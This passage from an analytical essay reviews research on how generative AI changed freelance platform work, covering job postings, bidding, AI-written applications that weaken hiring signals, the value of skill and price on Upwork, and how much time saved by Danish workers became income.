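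Growth rates can make the new work look larger than it is. If a platform had 1,000 writing jobs and 20 chatbot jobs, a 30% fall in writing would remove 300 jobs, while a tripling of chatbot work would add 40. Few of the writers could do the new jobs. GPT-4o's labels also call for some caution, because the model came out in 2024 and its training data may have included news about which trades had already lost work.

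The pattern was similar for image work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which briefly reviews platform research, reports that generative AI reduced postings for image creation by 17% and increased competition among freelancers. The 17% figure comes from *Who Is AI Replacing?* by Demirci and colleagues.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* that competition for each job increased because some clients switched to ChatGPT almost at once, while freelancers left the affected markets slowly and in smaller numbers. They argue that AI may also keep freelancers from leaving, because working faster makes it worthwhile to stay despite worse odds of getting a job. They estimate that generative AI cut the value of transactions by 31.5%, to about $2,030 a month in an average market instead of about $2,964. Some freelancers responded by moving into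 programming.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, translators on a large platform lost work and income after ChatGPT appeared, while web developers gained both. This is probably because a client could paste a document into ChatGPT and get a usable translation, but still needed a developer to turn AI-written code into a working website. In the terms of Autor and Thompson's model, AI took over the easier part of the developers' work and nearly all of the simpler translation jobs.

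Developers' pay held up for some time. According to Upwork, freelancers whose jobs involved substantial coding earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022, Axios reports in *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). US consumer prices rose by about 8% over that period, so the real gain was small unless Upwork had already adjusted for inflation. Demand for repetitive coding had dipped, but clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects.

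### AI jobs on Freelancer.com

Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, studied jobs in which the client asked for AI. They collected 1.8 million job posts and 52 million bids from Freelancer.com, where freelancers compete for jobs by naming a price. The data run from January 2022 to April 2024.

Only 1.7% of the job posts after ChatGPT's release involved generative AI, and more than two-thirds of those were at least partly software jobs. About half of the ChatGPT jobs were for building it into a program, and about a quarter were for using it to produce content that people used to make. Programmers therefore had the best chance of benefiting.

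The median AI job had a minimum budget 1.42 times as high as other jobs, but AI jobs attracted 1.88 times as many bids. If every bidder has the same chance of winning and the winner is paid the minimum budget, the average bid on an AI job is worth about 24% less than a bid on another job (1.42 ÷ 1.88 = 0.76).

Zhu and colleagues also used difference-in-differences to estimate that ChatGPT's release added about 750 AI-related posts a day. This can't be right, because by their own counts the daily average rose only from 15 to 29. Their comparison group was other job posts, which fell from about 2,600 a day to about 1,850, so the method counted the fall in ordinary work as growth in AI work. It assumed parallel trends, meaning that without ChatGPT both groups would have changed by the same number of posts, but AI-related posts couldn't have fallen by 750 a day from an average of 15. The fall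 of more than a quarter in ordinary posts matters more for most freelancers, but the study doesn't show how much of it AI caused.

Freelancers who bid on AI jobs had an average rating of 1.4 out of 5, compared with 0.25 for those who didn't. (The averages are low presumably because many accounts have no ratings.) The difference may mostly reflect how active the two groups were, rather than a tendency for AI work to go to people with an established reputation. Those who bid on AI jobs had sent bids to about 490 clients on average, and the others to about ten. Active freelancers have more opportunities to earn ratings, and they are also more likely to bid on an AI job by chance. If 1% of jobs involved AI and people bid at random, someone with 490 bids would almost certainly have bid on at least one, while someone with ten would have about a 10% chance.

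### Larger projects at similar hourly rates

Clients' demand for AI has spread since then. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work that OpenAI and Upwork released on 10 November 2026, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI is good for freelancers. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main results, which adjust for the type of work and the month of posting:

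| Measure | AI-related jobs compared with others |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price jobs | about 52% higher |
| Posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | about 41% more |

The second and third rows suggest that freelancers with hourly contracts got more work from each AI client, at nearly the same rate. If both differences applied to the same contract, it would pay about 43% more in its first 90 days (1.015 × 1.41 = 1.43), and nearly all of the increase would come from extra hours. That would help a freelancer with time to spare, but not one who is already fully booked.

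The gain from fixed-price jobs is harder to judge because Upwork doesn't know how long they take. If they also took 41% more hours, the 52% larger budget would raise hourly pay by about 8%, but if they took 52% more hours, hourly pay would stay the same.

Makhana Mornings notes that these are associations. Clients who ask for AI may be larger companies with larger projects, and adjusting for the type of work doesn't remove that difference. The budgets and rates are also what clients posted, which may differ from what they paid. Still, the small difference in hourly rates suggests that Upwork's 34% pay premium for AI work mostly reflects the kinds of jobs that involve AI.

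If clients combine tasks, the average project can also get larger while the total amount of work falls. Suppose a client used to hire a developer, a copywriter and an illustrator for $500 each. The client now offers $760 to the developer alone, who uses AI for the text and pictures. The average budget has risen by 52%, but total spending has fallen by almost half, and two of the three freelancers have lost a job.

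### Small contracts and entry-level jobs

On an earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was clearly reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Such contracts include translating an ordinary document, designing a poster or writing a few product descriptions. Upwork had played down the damage to simple work in its 2025 report *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, which described AI substitution as "real, but limited and transitional".

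Upwork later cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that the new forecast assumes both faster automation by AI and no improvement in the labour market. Upwork was also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search engine.

Even the lower forecast is above Upwork's 2023 revenue of about $689 million, a figure that Hui and colleagues cite. A platform can do reasonably well while people who sell small jobs do badly, because if it charges the same percentage on every contract, it earns as much from one $5,000 contract as from fifty $100 ones.

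The Huxiu article also cites Vollna, a data firm that counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, 20% in translation, and 27% in IT and networking. The large fall in IT doesn't fit the earlier pattern, in which technical freelancers gained work. AI coding tools were much better by 2025, which may explain the change. But Vollna's counts have no comparison group, so the declines could also reflect a weak economy or fewer visitors from Google.

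Beginners seem to have lost the most. Entry-level jobs fell from nearly 15% of Upwork postings in 2024 to less than 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level postings fell 29.3%, while all postings fell 19.1%. Nearly half of new AI-related jobs in IT and networking required expert experience.

However, most of the postings that disappeared in 2026 were for more experienced people. If nine of every 100 postings had been entry-level, a 29.3% fall would have removed between two and three of them, out of about 19 postings lost in total. Postings for more experienced people would have fallen by about 18%.

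Clients choose the experience level when they post a job, so the figures depend on how they use the labels. A client who once hired a beginner to build a simple website might now make most of it with AI and post the difficult remainder as an expert job, so the beginner loses work and an expert gains some. But if clients became more likely to tick "intermediate" for the same jobs, the entry-level count would fall without any change in the work available.

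Some small new jobs have also appeared. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) describes a Guardian report that listings for cleaning up AI output had risen 87%. Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for this work, as we would expect from Rajpal's argument about correction work. The percentage doesn't show whether these jobs replaced more than a small part of the lost ones.

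### Why top freelancers lose in one study and novices in another

The studies that compare experienced freelancers with beginners cover different work and different years:

| Source | What it measures | Period | Who seems to have lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs and earnings of writers and designers | To April 2023 | Freelancers with higher past earnings |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job postings in work that AI complements | To September 2023 | Novices |
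| Vollna, in 虎嗅网 | All Upwork postings | First half of 2026 | Beginners |

Both kinds of result can be true on the same platform. Suppose experienced writers go from 10 jobs a month to 8, and beginning writers from 4 to 3.5. Suppose also that experienced machine learning developers go from 10 to 13, and beginning developers from 4 to 3. A study of writing would find a larger loss among experienced freelancers (20% compared with 12.5%), while a study of machine learning would find that only beginners lost work. In writing, the client may accept AI text instead of hiring any writer, even an expensive one. In machine learning, the client still needs someone to design the system, but that person can use AI for the simple coding a beginner once did.

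The studies also measure different outcomes. Hui and colleagues followed people who had already completed a job on Upwork, so their data leave out beginners who never got a first job. Job postings include work that those beginners might have won, but they don't show who was hired. A client might hire a promising newcomer for an intermediate job, or a veteran who is short of work for an entry-level one.

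AI also changed between the studies. In early 2023, ChatGPT could write a passable blog post but needed a lot of help to produce working software. By 2026, AI agents could build and test simple programs on their own, so beginners in technical trades faced competition that hardly existed when Hui and colleagues collected their data. Clients have also had three more years to learn what they can do without a freelancer.

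The evidence that beginners lost openings is currently stronger than the evidence that top freelancers suffered most. The loss for beginners appears in both 2023 and 2026, and it doesn't depend on how researchers handle months without work. Established writers and illustrators may still have lost more money, since they earned more to begin with.

### Clients who use AI instead

Falling demand could mean that clients do the work themselves with AI, or just that they have less to spend. A July 2026 poll by Epoch AI provides some evidence for the first explanation. One in five employed Americans polled said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task, out of ten in the survey, that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common was data analysis (7.1% of respondents), ahead of reading documents (5.7%) and record-keeping (5.3%).

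Because the question combines coworkers with contractors, it can't show how much of this work freelancers lost. If one in ten of these people had replaced a contractor, that would be 2% of employed adults. The question also doesn't measure the amount of work, so someone who used to ask a colleague for one sales chart a year counts the same as a company that cancelled a freelance analyst's monthly contract.

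Many workers seem satisfied enough with AI's output that they don't need someone else to fix it. They used 66% of it unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. But they may notice fewer faults than a specialist would, particularly in work they used to give to specialists.

The smallest clients have probably replaced only some freelance work with AI, since fewer than a fifth of the smallest US firms reported recent AI use in the Census Bureau's surveys. But Hasan's interviews in Bangladesh suggested that clients can bargain down a price without using AI.

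### Drivers and robotaxis

Self-driving taxis are the main AI threat to people who drive for an app. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) reports Uber's warning that these taxis could eventually leave many drivers with less work. Some of those drivers turn to platform work when they need money.

Translators can use the technology that competes with them, but few drivers could afford a robotaxi. A chatbot might help a driver with a tax return or a complaint to the platform, but it doesn't let them carry more passengers. Skill also offers drivers little protection, because passengers rarely choose their driver and pay about the same for a veteran as for a newcomer. If robotaxis spread widely, people without degrees could lose more side income to them than to chatbots, although researchers focus more on online freelancing.

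### Work and income outside the platform

A freelancer who disappears from a platform may still have work elsewhere. A copywriter who gets on well with a client, for example, may invoice them directly to avoid the platform's fee. In the platform's records, this looks the same as losing the client to ChatGPT. Established freelancers have more clients to take with them, so such moves could exaggerate their losses.

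Hui and colleagues cite research from 2017 which found that freelancers rarely use several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring don't easily replace each other. But that research predates ChatGPT, and writers who lost online work after its release had a new reason to look elsewhere.

Closed accounts can distort the results in the same direction. Hui and colleagues collected profiles in April 2023, so their data omit anyone who had already left. Suppose 100 beginners earn $100 a month each. After AI arrives, 30 of them lose all their work and close their accounts, and the other 70 earn $95. Another 100 established freelancers go from $1,000 to $900 each, and all stay. A researcher who sees only the remaining accounts would find a loss of 5% among beginners and 10% among established freelancers. But across all 100 beginners, total platform income fell by about a third. Few people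 may have left within five months of ChatGPT's release, but a three-year study would need to account for departures.

Platform income is also only a small part of most freelancers' livelihoods. In the sample that Hui and colleagues used to study writers, the average was about $181 a month. A 5.2% loss would be about $9 a month, and a 14% loss would be about $25. But most freelancers earned nothing in a typical month and a few earned thousands of dollars, so the average doesn't represent those who depend on the platform. The same fall in platform income could matter much more to a student in Dhaka who supports a family through Upwork than to a US employee who edits one manuscript a year.

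## Whether clients still pay for skill when hiring

When work gets scarcer, how clients choose among freelancers matters more. A client who once paid extra for an experienced translator may now hire a cheaper one because AI has made translators' work more alike, so experience is no longer worth the extra money. Or translators may differ as much as ever, but AI-written applications make them harder to tell apart. Both would hurt skilled freelancers, but the client would still get equally good work only in the first case.

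### How a client judges a stranger

Clients on online platforms mostly hire people they don't know. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that more than 99.9% of applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com came from people who had never worked for that client. The client sees each applicant's price, short written application and past ratings, and can open a profile to learn more.

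Differences between applicants matter to clients. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, estimate that a one-standard-deviation difference in an index of freelancers' characteristics affects demand as much as a 38% change in wages. But the average client considers only 18 applicants, most likely the early ones, so a good freelancer can miss out on a job by applying late.

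AI makes some of the things clients look at much easier to imitate than others:

| What the client sees | Where it comes from | Can AI imitate it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Written application | The freelancer, for each job | Yes, in seconds |
| Profile title and description | The freelancer | Yes |
| Portfolio | The freelancer's past projects | Increasingly, since AI can produce the samples |
| Education and work history | Schools and employers, though the freelancer types them in | Only if the freelancer lies |
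| Ratings and reviews | Past clients | Not easily, because they require completed jobs |
| Price | The freelancer | There is nothing to imitate |

Written applications used to be informative partly because they took effort. Anyone could study a job post and explain how they would do the work, but the effort was more worthwhile for people who were likely to do the job well. Economists call this a costly signal. If a chatbot can write the same application for anyone, clients can no longer use it to tell careful applicants from careless ones.

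### Applications that no longer take effort

Galdin and Silbert tested this with the platform's records of about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score each application from 0 to 18, based mostly on whether the applicant had clearly read the post and understood the task.

Before ChatGPT, applicants spent about a minute and a half on average reading the post and writing their application. Those who took longer wrote more tailored applications and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailored application was therefore a rough guide to who would take care over the work.

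In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave many paying members a button that writes the application for them. By 2024, applications written with the button scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for applications from before ChatGPT. Among these applications, those people spent longer on scored lower.

| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
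| Share of applications from people with no previous job on the platform | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Value to clients of a better-tailored application | $26 | $15 |
| Value to clients of a better reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Share of awarded jobs won by the lowest bid | 23.7% | 16.4% |

Each dollar figure is the price cut that would improve an applicant's chances as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in their application or reputation. The later figures cover only jobs posted after 26 March 2024. The value of tailoring an application fell by over 40%, while the value of reputation rose by about 65%.

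In the last row, the lowest bid was less likely to win because clients had twice as many bids to choose from, not because they cared less about price. Each extra dollar on a bid hurt an applicant's chances almost exactly as much as before.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the button more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023. They measured how well each application was tailored to the job post by how many distinctive words the two shared. After the launch, the link between tailoring and whether the client contacted the applicant weakened by 52%.

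Tailoring also counted for less when applicants didn't use the button. Its link with callbacks weakened by 36% for their applications, compared with 70% for those written with the button. Some of these applicants may have used ChatGPT instead, but clients couldn't see which applications were written with AI and seem to have become more sceptical of all of them. Clients who had hired before the launch discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't. Clients also gave more weight to reputation, whose link with callbacks grew 22% stronger.

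### Where AI help raised an applicant's chances

AI can still help the person who uses it. Only members on certain paid plans had the AI tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare how applications changed among people with and without access. Users wrote much more tailored applications, and those who had written generic applications before improved most. This is another levelling effect, though in writing applications rather than doing the job.

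The effect on callbacks is less certain. Access to the button raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, from 7.4% to 7.8% per application. This result depends on the two groups having followed nearly parallel trends, and the researchers regard it as suggestive. People with access already had better reputations and sent about 19 bids per active week, compared with two for people without access. The cheapest plan with the button cost $8.95 and allowed 100 bids a month, while free members could send six.

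Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the AI-written applications within a minute of pressing the button to generate them. The same freelancer was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on the draft. An extra 3.2 minutes was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the chance of an offer, which averaged 0.44%. But people probably spend longer on jobs that suit them, so editing may not account for all of the increase.

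The clearest benefit came from a simpler tool, software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar in résumés. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which this software led to more hiring, and employers were no less satisfied. This is probably because employers can learn little from spelling mistakes about how well someone can do most jobs, so correcting them doesn't hide anything the employer needs to know. A skilled programmer with weak English could benefit, and only less skilled rivals would lose out. However, Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that clients for coding jobs had valued good English and other general qualities before ChatGPT, so the benefit may vary between kinds of work.

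In an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, summarized by Siddiq and Zhang, generative AI improved cover letters but made applicants with high and low expertise look more alike, so screening became less accurate. The difference between this experiment and the previous one fits the idea of a costly signal. AI help misleads clients when it makes applicants appear to know the task, but not when it only removes irrelevant mistakes.

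AI can also make it harder for freelancers to judge clients. Wiles and Horton found that when AI drafted job posts, clients posted more jobs but didn't hire more people. Siddiq and Zhang add that the posts became more generic and less informative. A freelancer with six free bids a month has few to waste on clients who were never serious about hiring.

### Hiring without useful applications

Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would happen if clients could learn nothing from written applications. They built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market in which more able freelancers find it easier to write good applications, and then removed the applications from the model.

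In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell 5%. Freelancers as a group lost about 4% of their gains from the market, even though they no longer had to spend time on applications. Clients were almost unaffected, because lower prices made up for hiring less able freelancers.

The most able freelancers lost work partly because they couldn't compete on price. In the model, they tended to have higher costs, perhaps because they had better-paid alternatives. Their public record didn't help them much either, since ratings, country and the other characteristics in the model accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. A client might see two programmers with 4.9 stars and be unable to tell which was better at the job.

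The simulation is probably too pessimistic about skilled freelancers, because applications kept some of their value after ChatGPT and clients can learn more through messages or calls. Galdin and Silbert also inferred "ability" from people's prices and the effort they put into applications rather than from a test, so a brilliant programmer who wrote careless applications would count as less able. The simulation also leaves out any help AI gives with the coding itself, which might bring weaker programmers closer to the best.

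### Measuring the value of skill on Upwork

Clients might ignore a cover letter because it is easy to imitate, yet still pay more for someone with ten years' experience. The loss of value of applications therefore doesn't prove that clients care less about skill, so Siddiq and Zhang looked at Upwork profiles, including education, work history and reviews.

Siddiq and Zhang collected 201,857 public profiles in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a type of work. These freelancers completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang divided the information on each profile into four parts: self-presentation (title, description and skill tags), credentials (education, employment and portfolio), reputation (past contracts, reviews and badges) and price.

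Most of a profile is text, so they used a language model to turn the text in each of the first three parts into a list of 384 numbers. A person can't interpret the individual numbers, but texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Legal translator, Spanish to English" would be close to "Certified translator of Spanish contracts" and far from "iOS developer".

For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang then fitted a model that used these numbers, the posted hourly rate and details such as average ratings to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get. They made every prediction for freelancers the model hadn't been fitted on. The predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in contracts between freelancers.

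To measure how much each part of a profile contributed, they fitted the model with every possible combination of the four parts. An invented example with only two parts shows the idea. Suppose the model predicts four contracts for a freelancer when it has no information, seven with reviews alone, five with price alone and nine with both. Reviews add three contracts if they come first (7 − 4) and four if they come second (9 − 5), so their contribution is 3.5. Price adds one or two, so its contribution is 1.5. The contributions always add up to the full difference, here 3.5 + 1.5 = 9 − 4. Statisticians call them Shapley values. With four parts, the formula is

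predicted demand = average demand + self-presentation + credentials + reputation + price

where each part can add to or subtract from the prediction. (The study uses the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts rather than the number itself.)

Finally, Siddiq and Zhang used difference-in-differences to compare how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed occupations. Their exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a worker could finish in half the time or less with a language model. Scores ranged from zero, for work such as audio production, to 0.8, for translation.

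The study reports that the combined importance of the three skill signals fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed trades relative to unexposed ones, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. The decline was similar for self-presentation (2.8%), credentials (2.4%) and reputation (2.9%). In the final year, the importance of the skill signals was down 10.1% and that of price was up 1.8%.

### What the 7.8% measures

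The 7.8% is a fall in the contracts that the model attributes to the skill signals, not a cut in the extra amount clients pay for skill. Much of it follows from falling demand, because contracts in the most exposed trades fell by about 7% relative to unexposed ones, and the four contributions have to add up to roughly that change.

For example, suppose clients order 8% fewer translations from every translator but still prefer good translators as strongly as before. A profile that identifies someone as a translator now predicts fewer contracts, so the contribution of the skill signals falls even though clients value skill just as much. It's much harder to tell someone's trade from a posted rate of $25 an hour than from their profile, so the model attributes less of the decline to price.

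Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total decline is mechanical. They put more weight on the rise in the contribution of price, which went against the general fall. But this rise is also ambiguous. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher prices tended to get more contracts, perhaps because clients took a high price as a sign of quality. If that tendency faded, a low price would hurt a translator's chances less, and the contribution of price would rise without clients giving it more attention.

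The summary in UCLA Anderson Review, which the researchers' own business school publishes, goes further than the study. It says that a competitive rate increasingly mattered more than a stellar portfolio or impressive credentials. The study shows only that the estimated contributions of price and skill moved in opposite directions, not that price now outweighs skill.

### Did strong profiles lose their advantage?

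Two further tests address more directly whether clients still pay for skill. In the first, Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers into two halves according to how much their skill signals had added to predicted demand before ChatGPT. The gap in contracts between the two halves narrowed by about 6% more in the most exposed trades than in unexposed ones, and by about 10% more in the final year.

The second test compared freelancers with higher and lower posted prices. Demand moved towards the cheaper freelancers, by about 3% over the whole period and 8% in the final year, though only the final-year result was statistically significant. Demand should have moved towards the more expensive ones if clients had started to use a high price as a sign of quality in place of a good profile.

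Both results fit the commoditization theory, but some of this narrowing could come from how demand is measured. As with Hui and colleagues' results for top writers, the same percentage loss counts as a larger drop for busier freelancers. This affects both tests because freelancers with strong profiles or high prices tended to have more contracts before ChatGPT.

Siddiq and Zhang also checked their results by randomly shuffling the AI exposure scores among the 102 types of work 2,000 times and repeating the analysis. If AI exposure caused the results, shuffled scores should rarely produce anything as large. But 35% of the shuffles produced a result at least as large for strong profiles, and 41% did so for prices. For the final year, the shares were 17% and 12%. The evidence is stronger for both changes happening together, which occurred in 4.4% of shuffles for the whole period and 0.5% for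 the final year.

The exposure scores look dated. Software development scores 0.05 and graphic design scores zero, so the study treats both as nearly unaffected by AI. Yet by 2026 AI could write software and produce images, and designers had lost work after image generators appeared in 2022. If clients also stopped paying extra for skilled designers, the study would have compared translators with another affected group and understated the change for translators.

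### What a profile from 2026 leaves out

Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026. They could rebuild ratings and reviews for earlier dates, but not descriptions, skill tags or posted prices, so a translator who added "AI editing" to a profile in 2024 would appear to have offered it in 2021. Prices are probably less of a problem, because people with high posted rates in 2026 also tended to have earned high hourly rates before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.85).

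The sample doesn't include freelancers who had closed their accounts, and neither did Hui and colleagues' data. This could bias the results in either direction, depending on whether stronger or weaker freelancers left. The sample also doesn't include anyone who got their first contract after 2022, so it can't show whether AI helped newcomers enter.

The model predicts who gets hired but doesn't show why. It doesn't include data on applications, who appeared first in search results or how many jobs a freelancer wanted. The mix of clients may also have changed. If companies that care about quality hired their own staff while small businesses with tight budgets stayed on Upwork, price would become a better predictor even if no client had changed their mind about skill.

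### Bidding for smaller jobs

Freelancers can also respond by applying for different work. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine, describes a study of 312,143 freelancers on a large platform. Those already active before ChatGPT's release sent 51% to 62% fewer bids afterwards. Some of this drop was probably ordinary turnover, since people who are active at one point tend to become less active later.

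In fields such as software and data analysis, demand held up better, but many more freelancers competed for the work. Established freelancers in these fields placed a smaller share of their bids on jobs worth over $1,000. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this change was especially noticeable among highly skilled freelancers. Manav Raj, one of the researchers, thinks AI lets less skilled people compete with highly skilled freelancers.

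Other accounts of the research don't support that conclusion about skilled freelancers. The working paper, *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024), finds that freelancers who faced more competitors turned to lower-value jobs, but that highly skilled ones were less likely to change what they bid for. The published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, reports that freelancers in exposed fields moved towards higher-value contracts, and that highly skilled ones were less likely to do so.

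Part of the disagreement may come from different comparisons. The working paper analyzes fields where demand fell separately from fields where competition grew, while the published version compares fields by their exposure to AI. Shares of bids can also mislead when the total falls so much. Suppose a freelancer goes from 100 bids, 30 of them for large jobs, to 45 bids, 15 of them for large jobs. The share for large jobs rises from 30% to 33%, even though the freelancer bids on half as many of them. The evidence that AI pushes skilled freelancers into cheaper work is therefore weak, and none of these results shows which jobs they won or what they earned.

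### Who gains when skill counts for less

Freelancers who charge less are the most likely to gain. In Siddiq and Zhang's final year, demand moved towards them in trades exposed to AI, and in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, clients hired them more often. But neither Cui and colleagues nor Galdin and Silbert found that clients on Freelancer.com had become more sensitive to price. Both studies covered mostly programming and marketing, and ended by mid-2024. Price may matter more in translation and writing, where clients can more easily get acceptable work from anyone with a chatbot.

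AI helps newcomers write convincing applications, and their share of the coding applicants that clients seriously considered rose from 8% before ChatGPT to 15% after. But clients now rely more on ratings, which newcomers don't have. Before ChatGPT, an applicant whose reputation was one standard deviation below a rival's had to underbid that rival by about 19% of the average price to make up for it. By 2024, the discount was about 33%. At that rate, a newcomer might have to do a $140 job for $94 to compete.

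Siddiq and Zhang find instead that reputation lost importance in exposed trades, but this is weaker evidence on this point because much of the result follows from the fall in demand. Cui and colleagues, like Galdin and Silbert, observed clients choosing among applicants for the same job, so a general fall in orders can't easily explain why reputation came to matter more in their studies.

If AI really makes freelancers' work more alike, clients gain because they can pay less for the same quality. They also pay less if they have only lost the ability to recognize good freelancers, but then they get worse work. For coding, there is some evidence that freelancers' work still differs in quality. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who had spent longer on their applications were still more likely to finish with a five-star rating, by almost as much as before. But the application itself no longer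 predicted the rating, and clients could no longer tell who had spent more time on it.

So far, clients don't seem to have suffered much. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that freelancers completed, and in Galdin and Silbert's data it fell by only about 1%. But a completed website can be slow or hard to maintain, and the client may not find out for months.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that clients make more short trial hires, so they can learn about a freelancer's ability from actual work. A trial could help a capable newcomer more than any cover letter, because it would also lead to a first review. However, Upwork has reported that AI is reducing demand for small contracts.

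## Whether time saved becomes income

A freelancer who works faster and keeps every client may still earn no more than before, and neither surveys nor platform records are a good way to measure the change in income. In surveys, people report what they believe AI did for them, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Platform records leave out what freelancers earn elsewhere. Payroll and tax records cover much more of people's income and go back to before ChatGPT, but they don't identify AI users, so researchers have to link them to a survey that does.

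### Time saved and pay in Denmark

The most thorough study of this kind is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* by Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), who had earlier measured the adoption gaps among Danish workers. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations to take a survey, and about 25,000 completed it each time. They linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

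AI users saved about 3% of their working hours on average, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Occupational averages ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. These figures come from workers' own estimates, which Humlum and Vestergaard converted into shares of working hours using fixed values. For example, someone who used AI once a week and saved 15 to 60 minutes each time counts as saving 37.5 minutes a week, or about 1.6% of their hours.

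At the end of 2024, AI users whose employers encouraged its use earned about 9% more than non-users in the same occupation without such encouragement, after adjusting for age, gender and experience. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups of users already earned more before ChatGPT appeared. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings instead, using difference-in-differences, they estimated an effect close to zero and ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. Upwork's 34% premium for AI work doesn't account for earlier differences in earnings.

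The result was the same for people who used AI every day, those who had adopted it by 2023 and those who reported saving more than an hour on days they used it. It was also similar for teachers, whose pay mostly follows central agreements, and software developers, who mostly negotiate with their own firms. Rigid pay scales therefore can't fully explain the result, although the estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

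### How small is the pass-through?

Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that reaches the worker as income. The earnings records alone don't prove that it was small in Denmark. If AI saved 3% of working time and raised pay by just under 2%, about two-thirds of the gain would have reached workers, and the average result couldn't rule that out. (The 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gives a tighter limit of 1% for the Danish effects, but the latest version of the study supports only the 2% limit.)

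Workers' own answers suggest a much smaller share. Among AI users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. Users reported average earnings increases of 0.05% without their employer's encouragement and 0.19% with it. Dividing these by the 3% time saving gives a pass-through of roughly 2% to 6%. The figure for encouraged users is probably below 6%, because they were more likely to report large time savings.

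Most of the saved time went to more work for the employer. Of the users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Workers may also have overestimated the savings, which would mean there was less gain to pass on.

The records cover only income from jobs. If a Danish accountant finished early and spent the evening on private bookkeeping clients, the fees wouldn't appear.

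### Users who changed occupation

Changing occupation was the only outcome in the records associated with AI use. By December 2024, users' hours in their current occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' hours. The link was strongest in IT support and also appeared among office clerks, but not among teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of formal education. AI may have helped people without the usual background get into IT support, or they may have changed jobs first and then turned to a chatbot because the work was unfamiliar.

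Earnings of AI users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. This gap isn't a good estimate of AI's effect, because most of the comparison group hadn't changed occupation and people often move for better pay. It would be fairer to compare these users with people who made similar moves without AI. Only about three of the 12 points came from moving to occupations that pay more on average.

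### Pass-through for people who set their own prices

A freelancer on a fixed fee who saves an hour keeps the whole benefit unless the client negotiates a lower fee, while an employee has to negotiate for a share of it. This is a good reason to expect more of the time saved to become income in independent work, but the freelancer also needs to find buyers for the extra hour.

Suppose an editor earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week and AI cuts the same work to 36 hours. Output per hour rises by 11%, and full pass-through would raise weekly income by the same percentage:

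| What the editor does with the four hours | Weekly income | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Sells all four at the old prices | $1,111 | 100% |
| Sells two at the old prices | $1,056 | 50% |
| Takes the time off | $1,000 | 0% |
| Sells all four, but all prices fall 10% | $1,000 | 0% |
| Sells two, but all prices fall 10% | $950 | −45% |
| Bills by the hour at the old rate and sells none | $900 | −90% |

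Pass-through can therefore be higher for independent workers than for employees, but it can also be negative. The editor in the third row is better off because of the free time, even though income records would show no gain.

The subscription price matters most for small side incomes. A 3% gain on $250 a month is $7.50, which doesn't cover a $20 monthly subscription. Someone would need to earn about $670 a month for a 3% gain to cover it.

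The Danish study is also less informative about falling prices, because it compares AI users with non-users and would miss a loss that hit both equally. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers were small, partly because 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings. That argument is reasonable for employees with steady wages, but freelancers in Bangladesh told Hasan that clients used the mere existence of AI to bargain prices down.

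### Pay in occupations exposed to AI

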